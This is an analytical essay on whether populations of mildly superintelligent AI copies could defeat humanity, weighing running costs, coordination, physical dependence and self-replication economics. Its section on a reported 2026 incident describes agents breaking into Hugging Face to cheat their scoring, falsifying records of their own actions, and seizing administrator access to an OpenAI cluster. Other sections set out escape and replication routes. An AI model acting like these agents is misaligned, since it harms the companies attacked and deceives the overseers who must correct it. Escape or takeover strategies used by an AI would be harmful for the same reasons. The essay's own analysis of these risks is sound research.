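This is right about the accounting, but it doesn't increase the number of human-level workers. Karnofsky assumes each copy is at human level by itself. If it takes a thousand copies' worth of compute to do one person's work, his 300 million copies amount to 300,000 human-level workers, whether we think of each worker as a slow genius or as a committee. The objection would succeed only if ordinary copies could work together on a large project without each first reaching human level.

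### Could human-level AI cost more than people?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, compares the cost of these systems with wages. If developers reach human level through larger training runs, without needing much more compute for each task, the system may well cost far less than human labour. Its owners could then put it to work at a large profit and spend the profit on chips to run more copies. Karnofsky relies on the same loop of earning and growing.

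Now suppose they reach human level by having the model think for longer. Each tenfold increase in inference compute can raise the cost of a task by up to ten times. With a hundredfold increase, the same chips could run 1% as many copies at launch, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed, so Amodei's copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Ord thinks there might even be a period in which human-level AI costs more than the people it could replace. (A later section asks whether researchers could use that period to study such systems.)

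If this happened, replacing workers would lose money and the loop would not start on its own. But human wages only weakly limit what companies would pay for a mildly superintelligent system. They won't pay $1,000 an hour for an AI to do what an engineer does for $120, but they might pay much more than that for it to solve a problem that no engineer can solve. Governments and AI companies might also run some copies at a loss to gain a military advantage or to speed up research.

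Inference compute is also adjustable, which weakens the argument further. Ord points out that a developer could spend 1,000 times the usual amount on a deep mathematical problem and only the usual amount on something more intuitive. Suppose that 1% of a population's tasks need a thousand times as much compute. The average cost is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11 times the usual amount.

The same chips could handle about an eleventh as many tasks, which is a serious loss but far smaller than a thousandfold one. A group of AIs trying to take power could use long chains of reasoning for its most important decisions and much less compute for everything else. The argument that such systems would cost too much to run in large numbers is much stronger if nearly every step of their work needs long reasoning.

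### What do AI agents cost by the hour?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for evidence that running costs were approaching wages. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. METR's chart of rising time horizons doesn't show what the models cost to run, so Ord tried to work that out.

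He defined the hourly cost as the cost of a model's attempt at a task divided by the number of hours a person would need to do the task. If an attempt at a two-hour task costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it often keeps paying for more computation long after this has stopped helping. Ord therefore used another METR chart instead of METR's actual spending on each model. The chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, shows how long a task each model can manage at each level of spending. Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across it and found where each model's curve just touched one. At that point, which he calls the "sweet spot", the model is cheapest per hour. Beyond it, longer tasks become disproportionately expensive, until extra spending hardly helps.

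The human software engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour at best.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its performance levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

GPT-5's cost can rise much faster than the length of the task. A 45-minute task costs about $10, while a two-hour task costs $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. The model also fails half the time on two-hour tasks, which are at its time horizon. If a user could recognise failures and retry until the model succeeded, each success would take two attempts on average and cost $480, while a person does the same work for $240.

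Ord found that models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. He calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and infers that practical use of AI agents will lag further and further behind what METR's headline results suggest.

Ord also gives a good reason to doubt the highest figures. OpenAI's models looked surprisingly expensive next to those of Anthropic and xAI, and METR's page suggested that the OpenAI prices were still estimates based on an older model, o1. The true costs could be several times lower, so he advises against relying on the finding that o3 and GPT-5 cost as much as people or more. At a quarter of the estimated cost, for instance, GPT-5 would cost $30 an hour on two-hour tasks, well below the human rate.

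All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, OpenAI with the GPT-6 Astra series and xAI with Grok 4.6. A later estimate for newer models is far lower, at roughly 3% of what people would cost for tasks at a model's 50% time horizon, with no increase in that share as models have improved. On this account, total bills rose because the models were doing longer tasks, which would also have cost more if people had done them.

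The two results conflict, and Ord's is the weaker guide to current prices because it relies on a few old models and some doubtful cost data. The shape of his curves probably still applies, though, with a model being cheap to run on work well within its abilities and becoming expensive near their limit.

### Can expensive reasoning produce a cheaper model?

A developer can use its most expensive reasoning to train the next model instead of selling it to customers. It can solve hard problems with the current model, remove the dead ends from the successful attempts, and train the next model to reach the answers more directly. High running costs could even be a reason to withhold a model until it has helped train a cheaper successor that is just as good.

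Ord illustrates the same possibility in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program started with a model that suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search process then used the model thousands of times to look ahead, which greatly improved play but required much more computation per move. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games against itself this way, then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had favoured. The new model played better without search, and better still with it. DeepMind repeated the process many times.

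This works well in Go because the rules determine who has won. It should also work in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It is harder to apply to work such as summarising a book, because it is hard to tell whether thinking for longer has made the summary better or worse. Ord suggests that a developer could generate many essays, edit them and keep the best, but this requires a reliable way to judge them. An AI might therefore become cheap to use for writing software while remaining expensive to use for planning a campaign or negotiating with a government.

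Even where the method works, the developer has to build the expensive model first. Producing the training examples then takes time and a great deal of compute, and the chips used for this can't run copies for other purposes at the same time. The method makes high running costs less likely to last, but the first system may still be expensive to run.

Researchers also disagree about how far training can replace thinking time. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. If so, most further progress would have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

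Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs, but it doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord took that figure mainly from a chart OpenAI published with o1, and the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. Better algorithms can also make reinforcement learning more effective. In one comparison, an improved method gained more than twice as much performance as an older one from each increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

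### How quickly do costs fall?

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that high running costs don't last. His study included only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it can't show how the price of the same capability later changes. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. It used about a ninth as many tokens but costs more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. Over a full year, the same rate of decline would cut the cost by a factor of about five.

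The decline has several causes. Developers train small models to imitate large ones, and they train models to reason in fewer words, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. New software makes each token cheaper to produce, and new chips do more computation per dollar. Epoch imagines an AI that can perform a complex task for $50,000. At the faster rate, the price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it would be $2,000 after two years.

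Epoch also gives reasons why the decline in cost might slow. A model may need some minimum size to be good at general, independent work, however well its developer trains it. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The measured fall in cost may therefore overstate how quickly real work gets cheaper. This matters a lot for a population of AIs that would have to earn money and make plans in unfamiliar situations.

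Other estimates of the decline range from 7% to more than tenfold a year, partly because they measure different prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied the list prices of text and code models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that AI's price was falling thirteenfold a year. Zhu describes that estimate as covering the cost of completing tasks with different models and amounts of reasoning.

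| What the buyer gets | Source | Period | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 7% |
| A token from an equally capable model | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls about 40% |
| A given benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| A score at the frontier | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
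| A completed task | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Falls 13-fold |

Price per token is the least informative measure of what it costs to get work done. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 for models of equal performance. But a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use if it writes many more of them, and Epoch AI says its earlier work on token prices isn't ideal evidence because it doesn't account for reasoning models.

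Zhu finds a much slower decline in price, even per token. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so nearly all the improvement comes from better models released at similar prices. Half the decline in Zhu's main index occurred in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough that it may have fallen moderately.

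The index covers the whole market, including models that nobody would choose on price alone, while Gundlach and colleagues focus on models with the best score for their price. Their estimate falls by almost half when they include every model. Zhu's main estimate also depends on how capability is measured, dropping from about 40% a year to about 29% without six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data.

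Zhu's data don't establish that the cost of completing a task at equal quality has fallen. They don't refute Epoch's thirteenfold figure either, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's study, and Zhu says they can't be used to test Epoch's result. The evidence is least settled on the cost of a completed task, which is the most useful measure for this dispute.

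The two results from Gundlach and colleagues are consistent because they describe different buyers. Suppose running the best model on a benchmark costs $100 today. At their rates, a buyer who only needs today's score would pay $10 to $20 next year, while one who wants the best model would pay $300 to $1,800. The second buyer pays more because frontier models have become larger and reason for longer.

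This extra spending accounts for more of the progress in some subjects than in others. When Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of running the benchmark constant, scores on the science questions improve only about half as fast. Extra spending accounts for much less of the progress in mathematics and software, possibly because reinforcement learning has improved models in those areas without directly making them more expensive to run. The cost argument is therefore stronger for answering science questions than for mathematics or software.

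### From lower prices to more copies

A lower price doesn't always mean more copies can run. If a company accepts a smaller profit, its customers pay less but its chips do no more work. If chips become cheaper, a developer can buy more of them, but those it already owns can't run more copies.

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these effects. They look at openly available models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can offer them, and then remove the effect of cheaper hardware. After that adjustment, the computation needed for a given result still falls by a factor of three each year. This is a better guide to how many copies a fixed set of chips can run than a five- or tenfold fall in price.

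Suppose the first mildly superintelligent system needs 1,000 times as much compute as people expected. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the same chips could run the expected number of copies after a little over six years. If the developer also triples its stock of chips each year (OpenAI's has recently grown faster than that), its capacity grows ninefold a year and the delay is about three years. At that ninefold rate, the delay is about a year if the system needs only ten times as much compute as expected.

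These delays could be longer if efficiency gains are harder to find for such advanced systems, or if the industry can't supply chips so quickly. They could also be much shorter. A developer with only a few thousand expensive copies might get the most value by having them work on making AI cheaper to run, and mildly superintelligent researchers might do that faster than people have.

None of these trends shows how much the first system will cost. Researchers can measure the cost of reaching a given score only once some model has reached it, so their estimates of falling costs begin after the expensive first success. The evidence does show that the best available models can be very expensive to use, and that the abilities of earlier models soon become much cheaper. The first mildly superintelligent system would by definition be at the frontier, so it could well be too expensive to run in the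 numbers Karnofsky imagined. An equally capable system a few years later might not be.

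## Would skill and numbers be enough to win?

Even if a developer can afford to run a very large population of mildly superintelligent copies, Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on those copies being able to defeat everyone else. Critics of this step doubt that intelligence brings much power, that the AIs would all be on one side, or that they could win while people run the power stations.

### How much power does intelligence bring?

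Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the gaps she sees in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. She defines superhuman AI as AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her objections apply directly to mild superintelligence.

Grace thinks people's power comes mainly from sharing discoveries and building on them over generations, and much less from how clever each person is. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob also lives among far more people, who have banks and the internet to help them work together.

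If Grace is right, a system twice as clever as any person can only buy a larger share of the technology that already exists; it doesn't get technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace thinks anyone who expects a single slightly superhuman AI to build better weapons than a whole society is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

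She allows for exceptions in fields that depend on a few outstanding people. If the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to a certain difficulty, the first AI to solve a slightly harder one has surpassed all of humanity, even though it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

This is a strong objection to stories about a lone AI, but Karnofsky imagines 300 million copies, which would be the equivalent of 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace says her argument doesn't rule out great progress by a set of AIs that are together more capable than a large number of people. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity already knows.

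Her argument therefore makes the number of copies matter more. If costs were a thousand times higher than expected, OpenAI could run 40,000 to 50,000 workers, only about half as many as the Manhattan Project employed.

Grace makes the related point that most copies would presumably spend most of their time on the jobs their owners gave them, rather than on taking power. If a population of 45 million workers could secretly divert 1% of its effort, that would equal 450,000 people plotting full-time, which would be a formidable organisation. If each copy cost a thousand times more to run, the same 1% would equal 450 people.

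### Money, rights and trust

Intelligence is only one source of power. Money, allies, legal rights and a good reputation also help, and AIs might start with none of them. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average.

One answer to such comparisons is that no clever person can make a million copies of themselves. The income figures show what a little more intelligence is worth to one individual, not to a population that can act together. A weaker answer is that people are too similar for the comparisons to tell us much about AI. Grace doubts this, because the gap between the best and worst human chess players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

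Grace's point about money is harder to answer. AIs don't need wages to work, so their owners would probably keep what the AIs earn. Karnofsky's loop of earning and growing would still run, but people would own the chips. The AIs would have to steal the money or gain influence less directly. Her example is an AI that writes good advertisements that also slightly advance its own aims.

People would also have AI tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022. Grace expects agents to keep an advantage in brief tasks and fast-changing situations, but much less of one in large, slow tasks. Similarly, someone who can multiply in their head has an advantage over someone who needs a calculator at the supermarket, but not when buying a house.

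She adds that employers have a reason to avoid agents they don't trust. If an agent is only slightly better than a person with good tools, and nobody can verify its goals, the employer may prefer the person.

These points make a gradual loss of control less likely while the gap in ability is small. They help less in an open conflict, because Grace expects agents to do best in fast-changing strategic situations. People with tools also have limited time to check what the tools produce, and buying more chips doesn't increase the number of people.

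Finally, some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and even a very capable AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. If persuasion and planning are like this, a mildly superintelligent system would gain little from its extra ability. Grace guesses there is a lot of room for improvement overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

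### Would the AIs be on the same side?

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against people. Grace describes a world where AIs have different aims because they have different jobs. One trades shares, another directs traffic, and a third tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make plans and anticipate their competitors, but none tries to seize the world, because nobody designed them to.

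Even an AI that cares only about its own goal might not find a takeover worthwhile. Grace uses her own wish for a good romance as an example. Controlling the universe would help her find one, but it would be too difficult and expensive to be worth considering. She accepts that a takeover would be easier for an AI than for her, but says it is an empirical question whether it would be easy enough to be the AI's best plan.

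She also tests the argument on corporations. They pursue goals that don't match humanity's and can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to wipe us out. One difference is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go home at night. A company staffed by copies of one model would lack that protection unless the model itself would refuse orders.

Grace concludes that AI is a reasonable thing to worry about, but she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

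### Would weaker AIs fail first and give a warning?

Another case for optimism starts from the fact that an AI must both want to defeat humanity and be able to. An AI that wants to but can't will fail if it tries, and everyone else will see the danger.

Suppose only one AI in a million is friendly and only one in a billion is capable of taking over. Nearly all AIs would then be hostile but too weak to win. Some would attack anyway, perhaps because they expected a stronger rival with different goals to replace them soon. People would respond with closer monitoring, stricter laws and more safety research. After each failed attack, these measures would make the next generation of AIs more likely to be friendly and less likely to succeed in taking over.

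People who argue this way give several reasons to expect capable AIs to be rare. All complex software has bugs, and developers mostly fix the ones that affect the work they are paying for, which doesn't include world conquest. Specialised systems may also keep beating general ones, so the best AI for a large project could be a group of specialised systems managed by one that isn't especially clever. And a plan to take over the world involves so many unknowns that no amount of thinking can replace trial and error, which takes time and might attract attention.

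One reply is that companies will train AIs in most of the skills a takeover requires, because they want systems that can plan, negotiate, find security flaws and run large organisations. General models have also tended to improve at many things at once. Even if an attack failed, the danger might remain, since people could go on to build a stronger AI.

The figure of one in a billion also depends on each AI being independent of the others, but copies of one model are likely to become dangerous together or not at all. In Karnofsky's scenario, moreover, no single copy could take over, but the population could, so the weakness of individual copies wouldn't be reassuring.

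Early failures could still be useful if people noticed them and reacted. Such a warning is most likely to come in time if AIs improve slowly and the first hostile ones are impatient.

### Who keeps the computers running?

A simpler reason some people expect the first slightly superhuman AIs to be fairly safe is that people can unplug them. These AIs would have no bodies or legal rights, and they would depend on people to maintain the power supply, cables and chips. A virus that killed most of humanity would also kill most of the people who keep the AIs running, and the survivors could shut down what was left. AIs that understood this would expect to lose a physical fight and wouldn't start one. On this view, at least a few years will pass between the first such systems and mass production of robots as dexterous as people.

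Karnofsky answers that AIs could recruit people and build up a protected headquarters before any fight began. Others add that AIs would need to keep only a data centre or two running, which is much easier than running a civilisation. Solar panels, for example, work without daily attention. AIs might also delay a fight and influence how their developer trains its next model, which might be able to do what they couldn't.

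These replies show that AIs might one day stop depending on people, but each route they describe would take time and secrecy. Keeping a data centre powered for a year is also much easier than replacing its chips, which come from a long chain of specialised factories in several countries. If the AIs needed enormous amounts of hardware, the physical objection would be even stronger, because they would have more equipment to maintain and hide.

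The objection is also a stronger argument against extinction than against defeat in Karnofsky's sense. AIs that need human technicians have a good reason to keep them alive but less reason to leave them free. The AIs would still need some way to force people to obey, so the question of how they would get weapons or human allies remains.

### Borrowing human industry

Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in the online notes to *If Anyone Builds It*. They think a superintelligence wouldn't need to grow into a civilisation of its own before it became dangerous, because it could use ours. It could run on existing computers and take control of existing machines. It could then have robots build better robot factories, or develop its own biotechnology using laboratories that make DNA to order, until it no longer needed people. They point out that humans built an industrial civilisation after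 starting naked on the savannah, while an AI would start with that civilisation already in place.

Part of this applies to mildly superintelligent systems, because renting servers, paying contractors and operating machines over the internet don't require intelligence far beyond ours.

The rest depends on much greater abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to use human infrastructure only until it has developed "a more advanced means of rearranging matter". Human scientists together have not managed this, so mildly superintelligent copies would have to rely on their numbers and speed, which again depend on low running costs.

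The need for experiments would limit how fast the AIs could do research. Exact calculations of how electrons behave are too large to carry out for all but the smallest molecules, so chemists use approximations and test the results in a laboratory. A superintelligence far above human level might find better approximations and need fewer tests. A mildly superintelligent one would probably have to work much as chemists do now, though with more researchers working longer hours.

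Human history is also a weak guide to how fast an AI could defeat humanity. People took many thousands of years to go from living on the savannah to building computers, and no one was trying to stop them.

### Does the argument need hundreds of millions of copies?

The essay *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* works through Karnofsky's argument and doubts his numbers, but still finds his conclusion plausible. It describes this view as weakly held and non-specialist.

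The essay begins with the difficulty of putting a huge number of new workers to use. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, create a hierarchy and keep people from getting in each other's way. Turning research into products takes longer still, because companies have to build and test prototypes, get regulatory approval and find customers. It isn't obvious that anyone could make good use of several hundred million AI workers within a year.

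There are ways around this. Scientific research may divide up well, organisations would have years to prepare while weaker AIs arrived, and more capable AIs could manage the others. This is consistent with the earlier point that losses from parallel work reduce the value of extra copies but don't eliminate it.

The essay argues that politics could make up for smaller numbers. At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. According to the essay, governments would probably pay for and direct much of the work even if computing becomes much cheaper. The first country to succeed might have a monopoly for only six months to two years. It would face great pressure to use its AIs for weapons, surveillance and control of territory before its rivals caught up.

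Governments would also want to protect the technology from spies and missiles. They might build fortified sites with their own power supplies and small, isolated staffs whose top priority was national security. Such a site would be almost exactly what Karnofsky calls an AI headquarters, and the AIs wouldn't need to trick anyone into providing it.

If this is right, the positions AIs hold could matter more than their number. Ten thousand copies that run a country's air defences could be more dangerous than ten million that answer customers' questions. The objection from cost is also weaker where governments are willing to run AIs at a loss.

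But this version of the argument depends more on human decisions, because governments would have to give AIs control over weapons and could decide not to. The essay doesn't work out how few copies would be enough. It sees "a decent chance" that AIs would work together if they turned against people, since similar systems should understand one another well. One reason it gives for doubt is that humans evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and still find it hard to make promises that others can rely on.

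### Extinction is harder than defeat

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

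The team examined three threats.

| Threat | Could an AI use it to kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to reach everyone or to ruin all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Plausible, but very hard | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI also reached them |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possible with much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of them without anyone stopping it |

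Total extinction is a demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The hypothesis therefore didn't fully hold, although he stresses that each scenario would be immensely difficult to carry out.

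The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted. It also asks why a very advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND examined.

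The Rotterdam comparison makes the threshold look too low, because a large army was already invading when the city was bombed. An AI without soldiers or robots couldn't occupy a country after frightening it. But the Observatory is right about the main distinction, which is between defeat and extinction. Karnofsky counts permanent captivity as defeat, so RAND's findings about survivors don't refute his argument. If a few hundred thousand people hid on remote islands, humanity would avoid extinction but would still have lost.

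Two of RAND's four requirements apply to defeat as well. The AIs would still need control over physical systems, and they would need people to help them or fail to notice. They might not need to survive the collapse of society, because AIs that ruled over people could keep society going and make people do the maintenance.

### How well do copies work together?

The debate about coordination relied almost entirely on analogies until July 2026, when many AI agents coordinated without permission and outside researchers were able to study what they did.

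OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by accident. An agent with one of these tasks found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined in.

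Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how their tests were automatically scored so that they could cheat. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one.

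The agents organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had worked on something that could be traced back to that agent. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, including ways to claim a job or veto another agent's plan.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time and pressed them to take part. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because large groups of people often struggle to get members to make sacrifices for everyone else's benefit.

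Of the 533 agents that had been in contact on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for the name of one agent that had refused, so that people could honour it.

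The agents were copies of more than one model. Greenblatt (2026), in his shorter summary of the investigation, says most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Different models therefore cooperated, though both came from the same company. The incident is good evidence against the idea that separate AIs with separate tasks will ignore each other, but it gives no evidence about AIs from rival developers.

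It is weaker evidence that AIs would unite against people. These agents had a common interest because they faced the same kind of test and expected the same kind of scorer. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the scoring software, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained false entries. AIs could use the same skills to deceive a person.

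The collaboration was also inefficient. Agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped. Together, the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time, but they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

The agents probably didn't need one. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tests. They held back because they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed the scorer would check how they got the answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. A group of people might have made the same mistake, but the episode is a reason not to assume that a thousand similar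 minds will catch one another's errors.

The investigation had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential material. They relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

Defeating a society would take far more than this attack did. The agents broke into one company over the internet. They had no weapons, income or human allies, and the attack lasted about two days. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A real takeover attempt would have to survive such interruptions repeatedly, against opponents who knew they were under attack.

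The slow response is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI's alarms didn't go off until 19 July, 11 days after the first message, according to 80,000 Hours. They were triggered by a separate group of agents, which had found access keys left behind by the first group and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs might get a headquarters by exploiting security flaws at the company that runs them. These agents got only as far as the access, and OpenAI could still switch them off once it noticed.

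## Could a few copies multiply on other people's computers?

A developer's hardware limits the number of copies only while the copies stay on it. In the appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers what might happen if a copy escaped. He imagines a slow-moving world that deliberately gives human-level AI only a tiny share of the available computing power. The researcher Carl Shulman describes such a world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The tinder is the computing power that could run AIs but is used for other things.

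This would start with a single AI that found enough security holes to break into some servers and make a few copies of itself. The copies would recruit a few people, earn money and spend it on more server space, until their human allies were running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, this might look like some people renting servers to trade on financial markets. Karnofsky thinks this scenario could in many ways be more dangerous than a world full of AIs, because the escaped AI would have little competition for servers.

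Prices are a reason to agree with him. If millions of AIs already do paid work, their owners bid up the price of computing power towards what an AI can earn with it, and an escaped copy has to pay that price too. If people have held AI back, the chips are used for less valuable work, and an escaped copy can outbid the current users. The real world is somewhere in between. The leading laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but much of the rest was busy.

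### When does an escaped population grow?

Suppose each copy earns r dollars a month and costs c dollars a month to run. The copies spend all their profit on running more copies, while people find and shut down a share d of them each month. Each copy has r − c left over, which pays for (r − c)/c new copies, so the population changes each month by

growth = (r − c)/c − d.

The figures that follow are invented. Let r be $6,000 and d be 20%. If a copy costs $3,000 to run, then

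(6,000 − 3,000)/3,000 − 0.2 = 0.8,

or growth of 80% a month. A hundred copies would become about 116,000 in a year. If a copy costs $7,000, then

(6,000 − 7,000)/7,000 − 0.2 ≈ −0.34.

The population now loses about a third of its copies each month, so a hundred would shrink to less than one in a year.

| Monthly cost of a copy | Monthly profit | Growth with 20% shut down | Share people must shut down each month to stop growth |
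|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3,000 | +80% | 100% |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | 0% | 20% |
| $5,500 | $500 | −11% | 9% |
| $7,000 | −$1,000 | −34% | None |

At $5,500 every copy makes a profit, but the population still shrinks because people shut copies down faster than the survivors can pay for new ones. The last column shows how running costs also affect the number of copies the police would have to shut down to stop the population growing. Each month, they would have to shut down as many copies as existed at the start of the month if copies are cheap to run, but only one in five if copies cost $5,000.

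The formula leaves a lot out. Earnings would probably fall as more copies competed for the same jobs. But a rich human ally could keep the copies running at a loss, and falling compute prices could make an unprofitable population profitable a year or two later.

Copies could also steal computing power instead of paying for it. Their growth would then depend on how many suitable machines each copy could capture in a month and what share of those machines people shut down. The amount of hardware each copy needs would still matter, because fewer machines can run a more demanding model.

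### What hardware does one copy need?

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ran a model with 27 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 122 billion parameters on two H100s, which are newer chips.

The largest open models need more chips. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes. Storing them takes at least seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or in practice a server with eight. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored in the same way, would need about 64 H100s. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, the price used earlier, renting two would cost about $3,650 a month, eight about $14,600 and 64 about $117,000.

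Those bills are for the first copy, and later copies can share its server. If each copy earned $6,000 a month, one copy on an eight-chip server would lose $8,600 a month, while three could cover the rent. An escaped AI therefore has the most trouble at the start, when it needs a whole server and enough paid work to keep the server busy.

A larger model is also harder to run outside a data centre, because the chips running it have to keep exchanging results. Fast cables make this possible inside a data centre, but the same exchanges would take far longer over the internet. A hundred home computers with as much memory as a good server could therefore still be a very poor substitute for it.

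The AI also has to send its parameters to the new machine. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks AIs like GPT-5.4 would almost certainly be caught because of their size. Sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would attract attention. At one gigabit per second, sending 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes, and sending the 10-trillion-parameter model would take 11 hours.

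This obstacle is smaller for open models. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, the agent found that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, so it didn't have to send a large file from its old machine. A copy of a secret model couldn't do this unless someone had published the parameters.

### Would a stolen or escaped model be worth running?

Ord and others have argued that high running costs make a stolen model less useful to the thief, who still has to supply the computing power. A terrorist group might not be able to afford to run a stolen frontier model much. A government could afford more, but a rival with more chips could still get more out of the same model. The argument also applies to a model that escapes, which would have to find its own computing power and would start with no money.

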